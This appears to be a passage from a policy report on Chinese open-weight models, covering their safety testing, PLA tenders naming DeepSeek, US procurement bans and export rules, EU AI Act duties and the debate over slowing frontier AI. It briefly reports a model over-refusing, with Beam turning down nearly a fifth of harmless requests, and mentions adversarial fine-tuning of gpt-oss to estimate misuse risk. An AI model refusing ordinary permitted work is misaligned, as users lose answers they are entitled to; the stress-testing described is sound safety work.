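The evidence on biology is more about refusals than ability. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured how often the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would count against a model even if it were useless for making a weapon.

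The American models in this comparison were closed and ran with their filters on, so the result doesn't separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is a better guide because it tested several open models from both countries. Refusal rates were low overall, at only 3% to 4% for a gpt-oss model on two sets of biology questions. On these tests at least, American open models were hardly more likely to refuse than Qwen3-Coder.

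### How developers test their models

Meta's report also contains a common argument for releasing a model. Its Code World Model performed no better on chemistry and biology than Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss and Llama 4, which were already public. Meta therefore thought the release was unlikely to increase the risk of a catastrophe.

The reasoning is sound for a single release, but it makes each company's decision depend on what others have already published. If Alibaba releases a more dangerous model, Meta can publish an equally dangerous one and say it adds no new risk. The argument also doesn't work for a model that leads the field. K3 got further in the simulated attack than any earlier open model, so Moonshot couldn't have pointed to an existing equivalent.

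Chinese developers differ in how they handle these risks. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no test results for GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training, which should be harder to undo than a trained refusal because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills. But Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro still did almost as well on ExploitBench as the leading American models had in July, though the test setups may have differed.

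Some American developers of open models publish more about their safety testing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and describes tests by outside companies. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, so its caution also denies ordinary users some useful answers. These figures apply only to the model as released, and users can retrain an open model. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained private versions to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve, which is a more realistic test for any open model.

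### What Chinese military documents show

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, publishes many of its requests for goods and services. McFaul and Bresnick (2026), in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe several that name Chinese open models:

| Date | What the PLA unit wanted | Model named |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A cyber training system with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek and others |
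| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| Not given | Command and control of groups of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek |
| Not given | Systems for "psychological attack" and propaganda | DeepSeek |

Reuters found DeepSeek in about a dozen tenders from PLA-linked organisations in 2025, according to Taiwan News (2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* concludes that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek, and that some powerful PLA institutions support its use while others remain sceptical of its usefulness.

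Before DeepSeek became popular, Chinese military researchers used Meta's Llama. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop them. The request in the table for "DeepSeek-70B" probably also refers to a model based on Llama, because DeepSeek's best-known model with 70 billion parameters is a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

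The documents can prove less than headlines about them suggest:

- A tender shows that a unit wanted a system, but not that anyone delivered it.
- A contract award would show that the unit chose a supplier, but not that the system worked.
- A research paper shows that its authors tried something, perhaps on a small scale.
- A patent describes an invention that may never leave the laboratory.

Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found had been built (Taipei Times, 2025). It could not authenticate every tender that Jamestown had seen, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese defence ministry answered its questions (IBTimes UK). McFaul and Bresnick say that public documents don't support comprehensive claims about the PLA's use of AI. The most sensitive projects are probably secret, so these records could overstate routine uses and miss important ones.

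A tender that names DeepSeek doesn't show that the company works for the military. Any contractor can download the weights, build a drone control system around them and sell it to the PLA without telling DeepSeek. Proving cooperation would require other evidence, such as a contract with DeepSeek or work by its engineers on the system.

### Does publication help the military?

The PLA would probably have had access to DeepSeek's models even if the company had kept them closed. DeepSeek could have supplied the weights privately, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse the government. Publishing the weights mainly saves the PLA time. A military laboratory or contractor can try several models without negotiating with their developers or revealing what it is working on.

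ChatBIT is a different case, because the PLA could hardly have obtained Llama except by theft if Meta hadn't published the weights. Publishing weights therefore helps foreign militaries more than it helps the military of the developer's own country. By the same reasoning, Chinese open models might matter most to the armed forces of countries that can't build a comparable model, or to armed groups that no frontier lab would accept as customers.

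The American military uses open models too. In November 2024, Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and Scale AI built a version called Defense Llama for military planning and intelligence work. American forces have the same reasons as the PLA to want weights they can run on classified networks. They can also study DeepSeek's published weights to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems built on them, which would be much harder if DeepSeek had given the weights only to the PLA.

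McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter chip controls instead of limits on publication. Private companies build China's best models, often on American-designed chips, and the PLA uses those models, so slowing the companies should slow the PLA. Tighter controls could delay the PLA's access to better models, but they can't take away the ones it already has. They would also do little to stop small projects like the one in May 2025, which needed only 16 H100s, far below the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

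## Restrictions on using Chinese models

Limits on China's access to chips don't affect the models that Americans have already downloaded. By early December 2026 the United States had barred DeepSeek from federal systems, but private companies could still use any Chinese open-weight model. The table lists the main measures, from mildest to strictest.

| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
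|---|---|---|---|
| Security warning | None needed | Nobody | Considered |
| Public disclosure of use | Not decided | American companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion |
| Procurement ban | Defence and supply chain laws, state orders | Government bodies and their contractors | In force, mainly against DeepSeek |
| Entity List | Export control law | Suppliers of controlled American items | Covers Z.ai and an Alibaba subsidiary |
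| Commerce Department ban on a foreign technology | Emergency powers law | Americans who deal in the technology | No known use against Chinese language models |
| General ban | Probably a new law | Everyone in the United States | Not enacted |

### Warnings and disclosure

US officials have considered having the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber director jointly warn against Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. The agency's September 2026 advisory was about distillation instead.

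The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters in November that the aim was to discourage use without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

Airbnb could easily comply with a disclosure rule because it chose Qwen itself. But a small firm that buys accounting software that uses Kimi K3 may not know which model it is using. Companies might also challenge the rule as compelled speech. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that required manufacturers to state on their websites if their products had not been found "conflict free". "We use Qwen" is a plainer statement of fact, so the disclosure rule would have a better chance in court.

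### Procurement bans

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release in January 2025. On 7 February, two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it from federal devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Commerce Department, the Navy and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia also restricted it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

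Australia and Taiwan also barred DeepSeek from government use. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The order affected the app but not copies of the weights on Italian servers.

The defence act of December 2025 contained the first nationwide American ban. Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI from DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. The section also bars contractors from using such AI in their work for the Pentagon, though the secretary of defence can grant waivers.

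The section also covers other developers. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) interprets it as banning AI from any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. On this reading, Alibaba's Qwen is banned whether or not the company stays on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to that list in June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A federal judge blocked some of the resulting restrictions on Alibaba in October, as Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports.

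The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a 2018 law on supply chain security to order civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The secretary signed the order on 24 July 2026, but DHS made it public only on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. Counted from the signature, that period ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the order became public.

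Contractors must make reasonable inquiries and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Some cases are clearer than others:

- A contractor answers citizens' questions for an agency with R1 on its own American servers. This is banned, even though DeepSeek never sees the questions.
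- The same contractor uses R1 only to plan its staff's holidays. This seems to be allowed, because R1 plays no part in its work for the government.
- An agency uses Cogito v2.1, which the American company Deep Cogito adapted from DeepSeek-V3. The order probably covers it.
- An agency uses a model that copies DeepSeek's published design but has newly trained weights. It is unclear whether this counts as a "DeepSeek implementation".

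The DHS order is broader than most of the reasons DHS gives for it, which concern DeepSeek's app and its servers in China. Two of the reasons also apply to private copies of the models. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes DHS's warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and MeriTalk reports a further warning that they could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content.

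The order is also narrow because DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer it names (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). It doesn't prohibit a US government website from using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, as Reuters reported in September that one was doing.

The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence have issued parallel orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the civilian order is broader because it includes products built with DeepSeek's models. Under regulations in the eCFR, the online federal code, such orders apply only to agencies and their contractors. China's commerce ministry nevertheless called the civilian ban an abuse of national security to suppress Chinese companies and demanded its withdrawal, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes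 U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### What the Entity List can do

BIS can add an organisation to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation threatens US national security or foreign policy. A listing restricts what suppliers may send to the organisation, so it does little to stop Americans from using what the organisation has published.

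Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, yet the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs its GLM-5.2 model. The same distinction applies to other dealings with Z.ai:

- A bank that downloads GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face sends nothing to Z.ai and needs no export licence.
- An American chip company that sends Z.ai unpublished technical data to make GLM run faster may need one.
- A cloud company that pays Z.ai a share of its revenue isn't exporting anything by making the payment. Treasury sanctions could stop the payment, but the Entity List doesn't.

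A listing could still discourage use. A large company might avoid a listed developer because of the publicity, or because it fears that sanctions will follow.

A US government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the BIS blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). At that point, in June 2026, BIS had added no one to the list since the previous October, the Miami Herald reported.

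On 23 November BIS listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, together with Megaspeed and several related companies. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. The listing makes it harder for Apex to buy chips but doesn't restrict the use of Qwen.

### Blocking a foreign technology

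The Commerce Department could also restrict American users directly. A 2019 executive order lets it prohibit the purchase, import, installation or use of information technology from a "foreign adversary", including China, if it finds an unacceptable security risk. The order is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

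In 2024 the department used this power to ban sales and updates of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It later restricted Chinese software in internet-connected cars. A similar order could bar American cloud companies from hosting Kimi K3, or ban its use nationwide.

The Kaspersky ban did not make it illegal to keep using the software. Outlawing its use was unnecessary because antivirus software soon becomes ineffective without updates. A copy of K3, however, would still work as well a year after a ban, although newer models would make it less attractive. Stopping its use would therefore require a stricter order than the Kaspersky ban, which would be harder to enforce.

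### Enforcing a ban

App stores and payment companies can make DeepSeek's own service hard to use, although users can get around a block with a VPN, which hides where they are connecting from. Published weights are harder to restrict. Tom's Hardware notes that copies exist on several public sites and on file-sharing networks, where no single company can delete them. A company that already has the files can also run the model offline.

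If regulators told Hugging Face to block every copy of K3, the site could recognise exact copies by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But converting the weights to another format or fine-tuning them changes the hash. An American company could also rename its derivative and offer it only through an API, so outsiders could examine its answers but not its weights.

Regulators would also have to decide when a model derived from a Chinese one no longer counts as Chinese. A lightly fine-tuned Qwen model would clearly still count. An American model trained on Qwen's outputs but containing none of its weights is much harder to classify. Banning such models would affect much of the American industry, but exempting them would leave developers an obvious way around the ban.

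A ban would probably be easiest to enforce on the largest models. Few organisations can run K3 themselves, so most American customers depend on a limited number of hosts, which the government can inspect and fine. A student running a small Qwen model on a laptop is much harder to find. A ban could therefore end most overt commercial use of the largest Chinese models without removing Chinese models from the country.

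### Free speech and informational materials

In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Fordham University law professor Sharma (2026) doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. Every restriction Congress has passed so far applies to the government's own purchases.

One obstacle is an exemption that Congress added to IEEPA in 1988, which bars the president from using the act to stop imports of "information or informational materials", such as books and films. Congress extended the exemption to every format in 1994. Two federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

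Opponents of a ban could argue that weights are information in a newer format. The government could reply that a model is software that performs tasks, not something people read or watch. No court appears to have decided this question. Congress could avoid the question by passing a separate law, as it did for TikTok in 2024, but that law would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

Moonshot has no free-speech rights when it publishes from Beijing, but Americans have a right to receive foreign material. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. A researcher who wants to study Qwen could make a similar claim.

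Courts have also allowed restrictions on what software does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that computer code was speech, but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A ban on Chinese models would therefore be easier to defend if it were based on cyberattacks or insecure code. If the government banned the models because they repeat the Communist Party's views, it would be restricting speech because of its content, which courts rarely permit.

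The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, mainly because the app could give China data on 170 million Americans. That reasoning would support restrictions on DeepSeek's app, but gives much less support for restricting a self-hosted model, which sends no data to its developer.

### The debate after Kimi K3

Kimi K3's launch on 16 July 2026 revived several proposals that the administration had paused because of internal concerns about their effect on markets. One would add Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. Another was an executive order that would make American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host. An executive order can't normally give customers a new right to sue a private company, so the order would have to rely on existing law.

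Officials told Axios that they might not need a ban, according to Tom's Hardware. They hoped that procurement rules, the threat of listings and public pressure would persuade companies to drop Chinese models. DHS then signed its DeepSeek order on 24 July, and officials were discussing the disclosure plan by November, both of which fit that strategy.

Seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the removal of Huawei equipment from American telephone networks. Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into American companies' use of the models and wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure plan and told Reuters that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure. Supporters of restrictions also fear that Beijing is using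 cheap models to make American companies dependent on China.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, warned that a ban would give OpenAI and Anthropic control of the market. Both men come from venture capital, and many start-ups financed by venture capital firms save money by using cheap models. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other companies that signed July's open letter also had commercial reasons to oppose broad restrictions.

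OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers from a ban, but that doesn't prove they asked for one. Anthropic publicly opposed a blanket ban. The administration had its own reasons for caution, since it wanted to avoid another dispute with Beijing and generally opposed regulating AI.

### Are Chinese models the new Huawei?

The senators' comparison with Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, suggests this argument:

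1. Chinese suppliers offer a cheap product, and customers come to depend on it.
2. The supplier keeps access to the product and could use it to spy or to cut off service.
3. Removing the product later costs much more than refusing it at the start.
4. The United States should therefore exclude Chinese models now.

The first premise could become true. Sharma argues that users depend more on the supplier's next release than on the weights they already have. A company that has built its tools and trained its engineers around Qwen may find it hard to switch if Alibaba stops publishing new versions. Sharma considers this dependence shallow for now because users can still retrain on an American model within months.

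The second premise holds for the Chinese companies' own apps and APIs, but not for self-hosted weights. A telephone company may need Huawei's updates, spare parts and engineers, which give Huawei continuing access to its network. Moonshot has no such connection to a copy of K3 on a bank's servers and can't switch it off. Sharma notes that even in Huawei's case, there is no publicly confirmed example of a state using a backdoor in the equipment for espionage.

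The effort to replace Huawei equipment is strong evidence for the third premise. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished after six years. Engineers had to remove the old equipment and install replacements at each site.

Replacing a model involves no such work. A company that uses K3 through a host can redirect its requests to another model, then adjust its instructions and repeat its tests. If it has fine-tuned K3, it can train an American model on the same data. The list prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol are a third lower than K3's, so some users might save money, but users of the cheapest Chinese models would probably pay more. Switching could also become harder as companies connect more of their systems to one model.

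A company that wants to comply can remove a model quickly, but restrictions on models are harder to enforce than those on network equipment. An inspector can find a Huawei antenna on a mast, but not a renamed copy of Qwen hidden on a private server.

Sharma concludes that the Huawei precedent supports bans on government purchases, along with security inspections of both open and closed models. Congress could go further without imposing a general ban. Freshfields compares the Pentagon's DeepSeek rule with Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which restricted Huawei equipment. Section 889 also stops agencies from hiring companies that rely on such equipment, even outside their government work. A similar rule for AI would make companies choose between federal contracts and using Chinese models for any purpose.

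## Dependence abroad and international governance

A country that builds on a Chinese open-weight model can keep using its copy, but it could lose access to future models. How much that loss would matter depends on what alternatives the country has.

### What a country keeps if releases stop

Dependence on a supplier can be measured by the harm a user would suffer if the supplier stopped, once the user had moved to the best substitute:

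harm = value of the supplier's future models − value of the best substitute + cost of switching.

If DeepSeek stopped publishing, a ministry that runs V4 on its own servers would keep the weights, everything it had added to them and the right to use both, since the MIT licence has no end date. It would no longer receive corrections, software for new chips or the next generation of models from DeepSeek.

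The ministry's model would keep working but fall behind. Kimi K3 was about 5 points below the leader on Epoch AI's index when it came out. If the frontier kept advancing at its usual pace of 14 points a year, the model would be about 19 points behind a year later. That gap would hardly matter for translating forms, but it would matter for defending a network against attackers with newer models.

With an American API, a foreign customer can lose the current model too, as users of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos did in June 2026.

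| | Own copy of a Chinese model | Chinese model rented from an American cloud | American closed model through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop current use | Nobody abroad | The cloud company or Washington | The developer or Washington |
| What the user has left | The model and all adaptations | The public weights, to run elsewhere | Its own data and prompts |
| Who can withhold the next model | The developer or Beijing | The developer, Beijing, the cloud company or Washington | The developer or Washington |

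The first column applies only if the user has enough chips, which may come from another foreign supplier. The "sovereign AI" system that Malaysia announced in 2025 consisted of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei chips. Sharma recounts that the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia could have kept DeepSeek's weights whatever happened, but it could not have been sure of getting new Huawei chips.

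Sharma thinks China is trying to tie these layers together. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. The layers are still only loosely tied, because engineers can move a Chinese model to American chips in days.

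### National models built on Chinese weights

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from the government's AI programme, Geniac. The model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Geniac also helped pay for a model that the Japanese company Abeja based on Alibaba's Qwen.

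Rakuten will need a new base for its next model unless it trains one itself. If DeepSeek stopped releasing the weights of new models, Rakuten would have to use an existing open DeepSeek model or switch to another family. It would lose some engineering work, but it could reuse its main contribution, the Japanese training text, with any of these models.

Singapore has spread this risk. Its national AI programme built one version of Sea-Lion, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen, and others on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Sharma describes this mix of American and Chinese base models as a deliberate hedge. The hedge works only while the programme keeps working with both, since a team that has used only Qwen for three years will have tools and habits that fit Qwen.

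South Korea wants to avoid building on foreign models altogether. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build models from scratch with public support. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, whose model processed images with a component taken from Qwen, including its weights. Critics accused another team, Upstage, of adapting a Z.ai model, and the company responded by publicly showing its training records.

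The Korean programme gives a stricter meaning to "national model" than the Japanese one:

- A team that copies DeepSeek's published design but trains new weights has a national model under the Korean rule. It needs nothing further from DeepSeek.
- Naver Cloud trained its own language model but borrowed a trained component. It failed, although it could have replaced the component fairly cheaply.
- Rakuten AI 3.0 would fail outright, but Japan was willing to fund it.

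Korea's rule gives the country more independence, but each team has to pay for a full training run and may still end up with a weaker model than the one it could have downloaded. A hospital that needs good Korean summaries this year may be better off with an adapted version of the downloaded model. The argument for training from scratch is that the country keeps people who know how to do it, and it would need those people most of all if open-weight releases stopped.

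India's debate is more about keeping the ability to switch between models. Kotasthane and colleagues advise the country to use both American and Chinese models and to build its own strength in applications, industrial data and fine-tuning for particular fields. They see a risk of path dependence, in which early choices make it harder to change course later. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) applies this concern to MOFCOM's October draft, under which Indian companies could keep using the Qwen and DeepSeek models they have but could not count on future ones.

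One alternative to Chinese models is the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia formed in March 2026 to develop open models with partners including India's Sarvam and France's Mistral. Relying on the coalition's models would make India less dependent on Beijing's decisions but more dependent on Nvidia. A company can get some of the same protection without waiting for a national policy by regularly testing two model families on its tasks.

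### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed the organization a year earlier, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026). The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos.

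WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its mandate is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to the agreement quoted in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference the next day that every nation needed a seat at the table.

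At the same conference, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and offered to cooperate with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He also called for AI to stay under human control and objected to stretching the idea of national security, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

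WAICO's mandate, as Xinhua reports it, gives open models no formal role. Chinese policy links them to WAICO, because open models are the most useful thing China can offer members that can't afford to train their own. According to Homeland Security Newswire, WAICO will spread these models abroad and could also ration them. China's planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the country's standards body is drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

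For now, WAICO members have no special advantage, because anyone in Paris or Chicago can download Qwen on the same terms as a ministry in Islamabad. That would change if MOFCOM started refusing public releases while allowing WAICO members to get the weights privately. There is no sign of such a plan. A member that wants protection in case public releases stop would need a written promise of access to future models, which the reported terms don't include.

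### The American AI export programme

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. Groups of companies can propose export packages that combine chips, data centres or cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. The government's lenders and diplomats can support the packages it selects.

The programme and WAICO address different needs. The American packages include the computing power a country needs to run a model, which WAICO has not promised. But the order doesn't require the model to be open, so a buyer could end up with an American data centre and an API that the US government can switch off. Sharma says American export programmes remain "closer to paper than practice" and that closed services create the dependence that sovereign AI projects want to escape. She recommends open American models with affordable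 computing power and financing. American cloud companies already have a strong position, however, and many African projects run on their servers.

### Open weights under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the developer of a model, wherever it is based, once the model is on the European market. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Under guidelines the European Commission published that July, uploading a model to a public site for download counts as placing it on the market. A Chinese company can therefore come under the act even if it has no office or paying customers in Europe.

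Developers of open models are partly exempt. They don't have to appoint a representative in the EU or write technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with European copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

The exemption applies only if the licence leaves users free to run, change and pass on the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement or restrict use above a certain size. DeepSeek's MIT licence qualifies, but Moonshot's licence for K3 probably doesn't, because it requires large hosts to have an agreement with the company.

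The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, even if the weights are public. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, the threshold corresponds to

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion training tokens.

Moonshot trained the smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is very likely above the EU's threshold. K2, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below it, and so is DeepSeek-V3. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in MOFCOM's draft, so the AI Act can cover Chinese models that China would control only because of their size or ranking.

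A few cases show who is responsible:

- A Spanish bank fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 on its own letters. It doesn't become the model's developer, because under the guidelines that normally takes at least a third of the original training compute, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP here.
- A French company puts K3 into a product. Moonshot remains responsible for the model, and the French company for its product.
- Moonshot forbids all use of its next model in the EU, and a German company sells a product with it anyway. The German company then counts as the model's provider.

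The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order developers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. DeepSeek's revenue is about $1 billion a year, so 3% would be about $30 million. Models on the market before August 2025, such as R1, K2 and Qwen3, have until August 2027 to comply.

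The Commission has to send a company preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, so a fine in the first four months would have been unusually quick. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would also be hard. An order to withdraw K3 could remove it from European hosts, but not from the servers of a university that had already downloaded it. The act is therefore most likely to change an open model before its release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, which explains how to meet the act's obligations. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

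### Can democracies slow down while China publishes?

Chinese open models also come up in the debate about whether the United States could slow the development of more powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek coordination with authoritarian states.

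He also set a limit on this. Democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects will pull ahead. He wants the lead to be as large as possible, and so supports chip controls and measures against distillation. Others use the same reasoning to reject any slowdown. The argument runs:

1. American labs lead Chinese ones by only a few months.
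2. If the Americans slowed down, Chinese developers would continue at their present speed.
3. China would not agree to slow down as well.
4. A Chinese lead would be dangerous.
5. Democracies can therefore slow down by a few months at most.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, replied in December 2026 that Washington implicitly takes the view that "the larger, the better" applies to the lead, which would never permit a slowdown.

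#### The size of the lead

The best Chinese open models of 2026 are four to nine months behind the best American models, based on Epoch AI's scores. Estimates that allow for unreleased models are a little higher. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's average of seven because American labs hold their models back for longer than Chinese labs do. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the American lead at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

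In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei again rejected a full pause, but Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the delay very substantial, given that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of such a lead.

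He also wants a law that would bar developers from using a much more capable new model to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, three waits would add up to six to nine months and could erase the whole lead. The actual delay should be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that the length of a lead in months is a poor measure of danger. A country might have the best model and still lack the factories to build drones, or fall behind again with the next release. This is a fair criticism of premise 4, which depends on one side having a particular capability that the other can't counter. Cyberattack comes closest to being such a capability, because a few months with a much better model could be enough to find flaws that the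 other side hasn't repaired.

#### How far followers depend on the leaders

The second premise is the weakest. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They distil American models, copy methods that others already tested, and buy training data and practice tasks months later for less.

Drawing on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, ChinaTalk writes that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about half, to the 6 to 7 months that evaluators observe. Chhabra likewise thinks the lead would be closer to 18 months without distillation, though Anthropic is lobbying for measures against the practice.

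These figures change the size of Amodei's limit. If American labs stopped improving their models completely and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the Chinese developers would catch up in about 7 months. But they could no longer learn from better American models, and on their own computing power they are 13 months behind the old American schedule, so catching up could take up to 13 months. If American labs slowed to half speed instead, it would take 14 to 26 months.

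The upper figures are probably too high, because Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned and could use existing American models for research. The estimate of distillation's value also rests on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Still, the observed lag is a cautious lower limit for a slowdown, and the true limit is likely higher.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much a cap on computing power would shorten the American labs' lead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, halving the labs' computing power would shorten it by about 3 months (13 ÷ 4). ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

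Delaying the release of models may set American labs back even less. If they waited six months longer and Chinese developers lost six months of material to learn from, the gap between them would hardly change. But the labs' defences against distillation also limit what Chinese developers can learn from American models. If those defences already work as well as Anthropic reports, a delay would deprive Chinese developers of little more.

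Qian examines other advantages that people expect to put China ahead of the United States. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese and American labs also train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet data. Qian argues convincingly that none of these would decide a race within a year or two. The claim that anxiety matters more than evidence in Washington is harder to check because it rests partly on conversations there.

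#### Whether China would reciprocate

China's first response to Amodei was hostile. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the essay fearmongering and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) questioned his motives.

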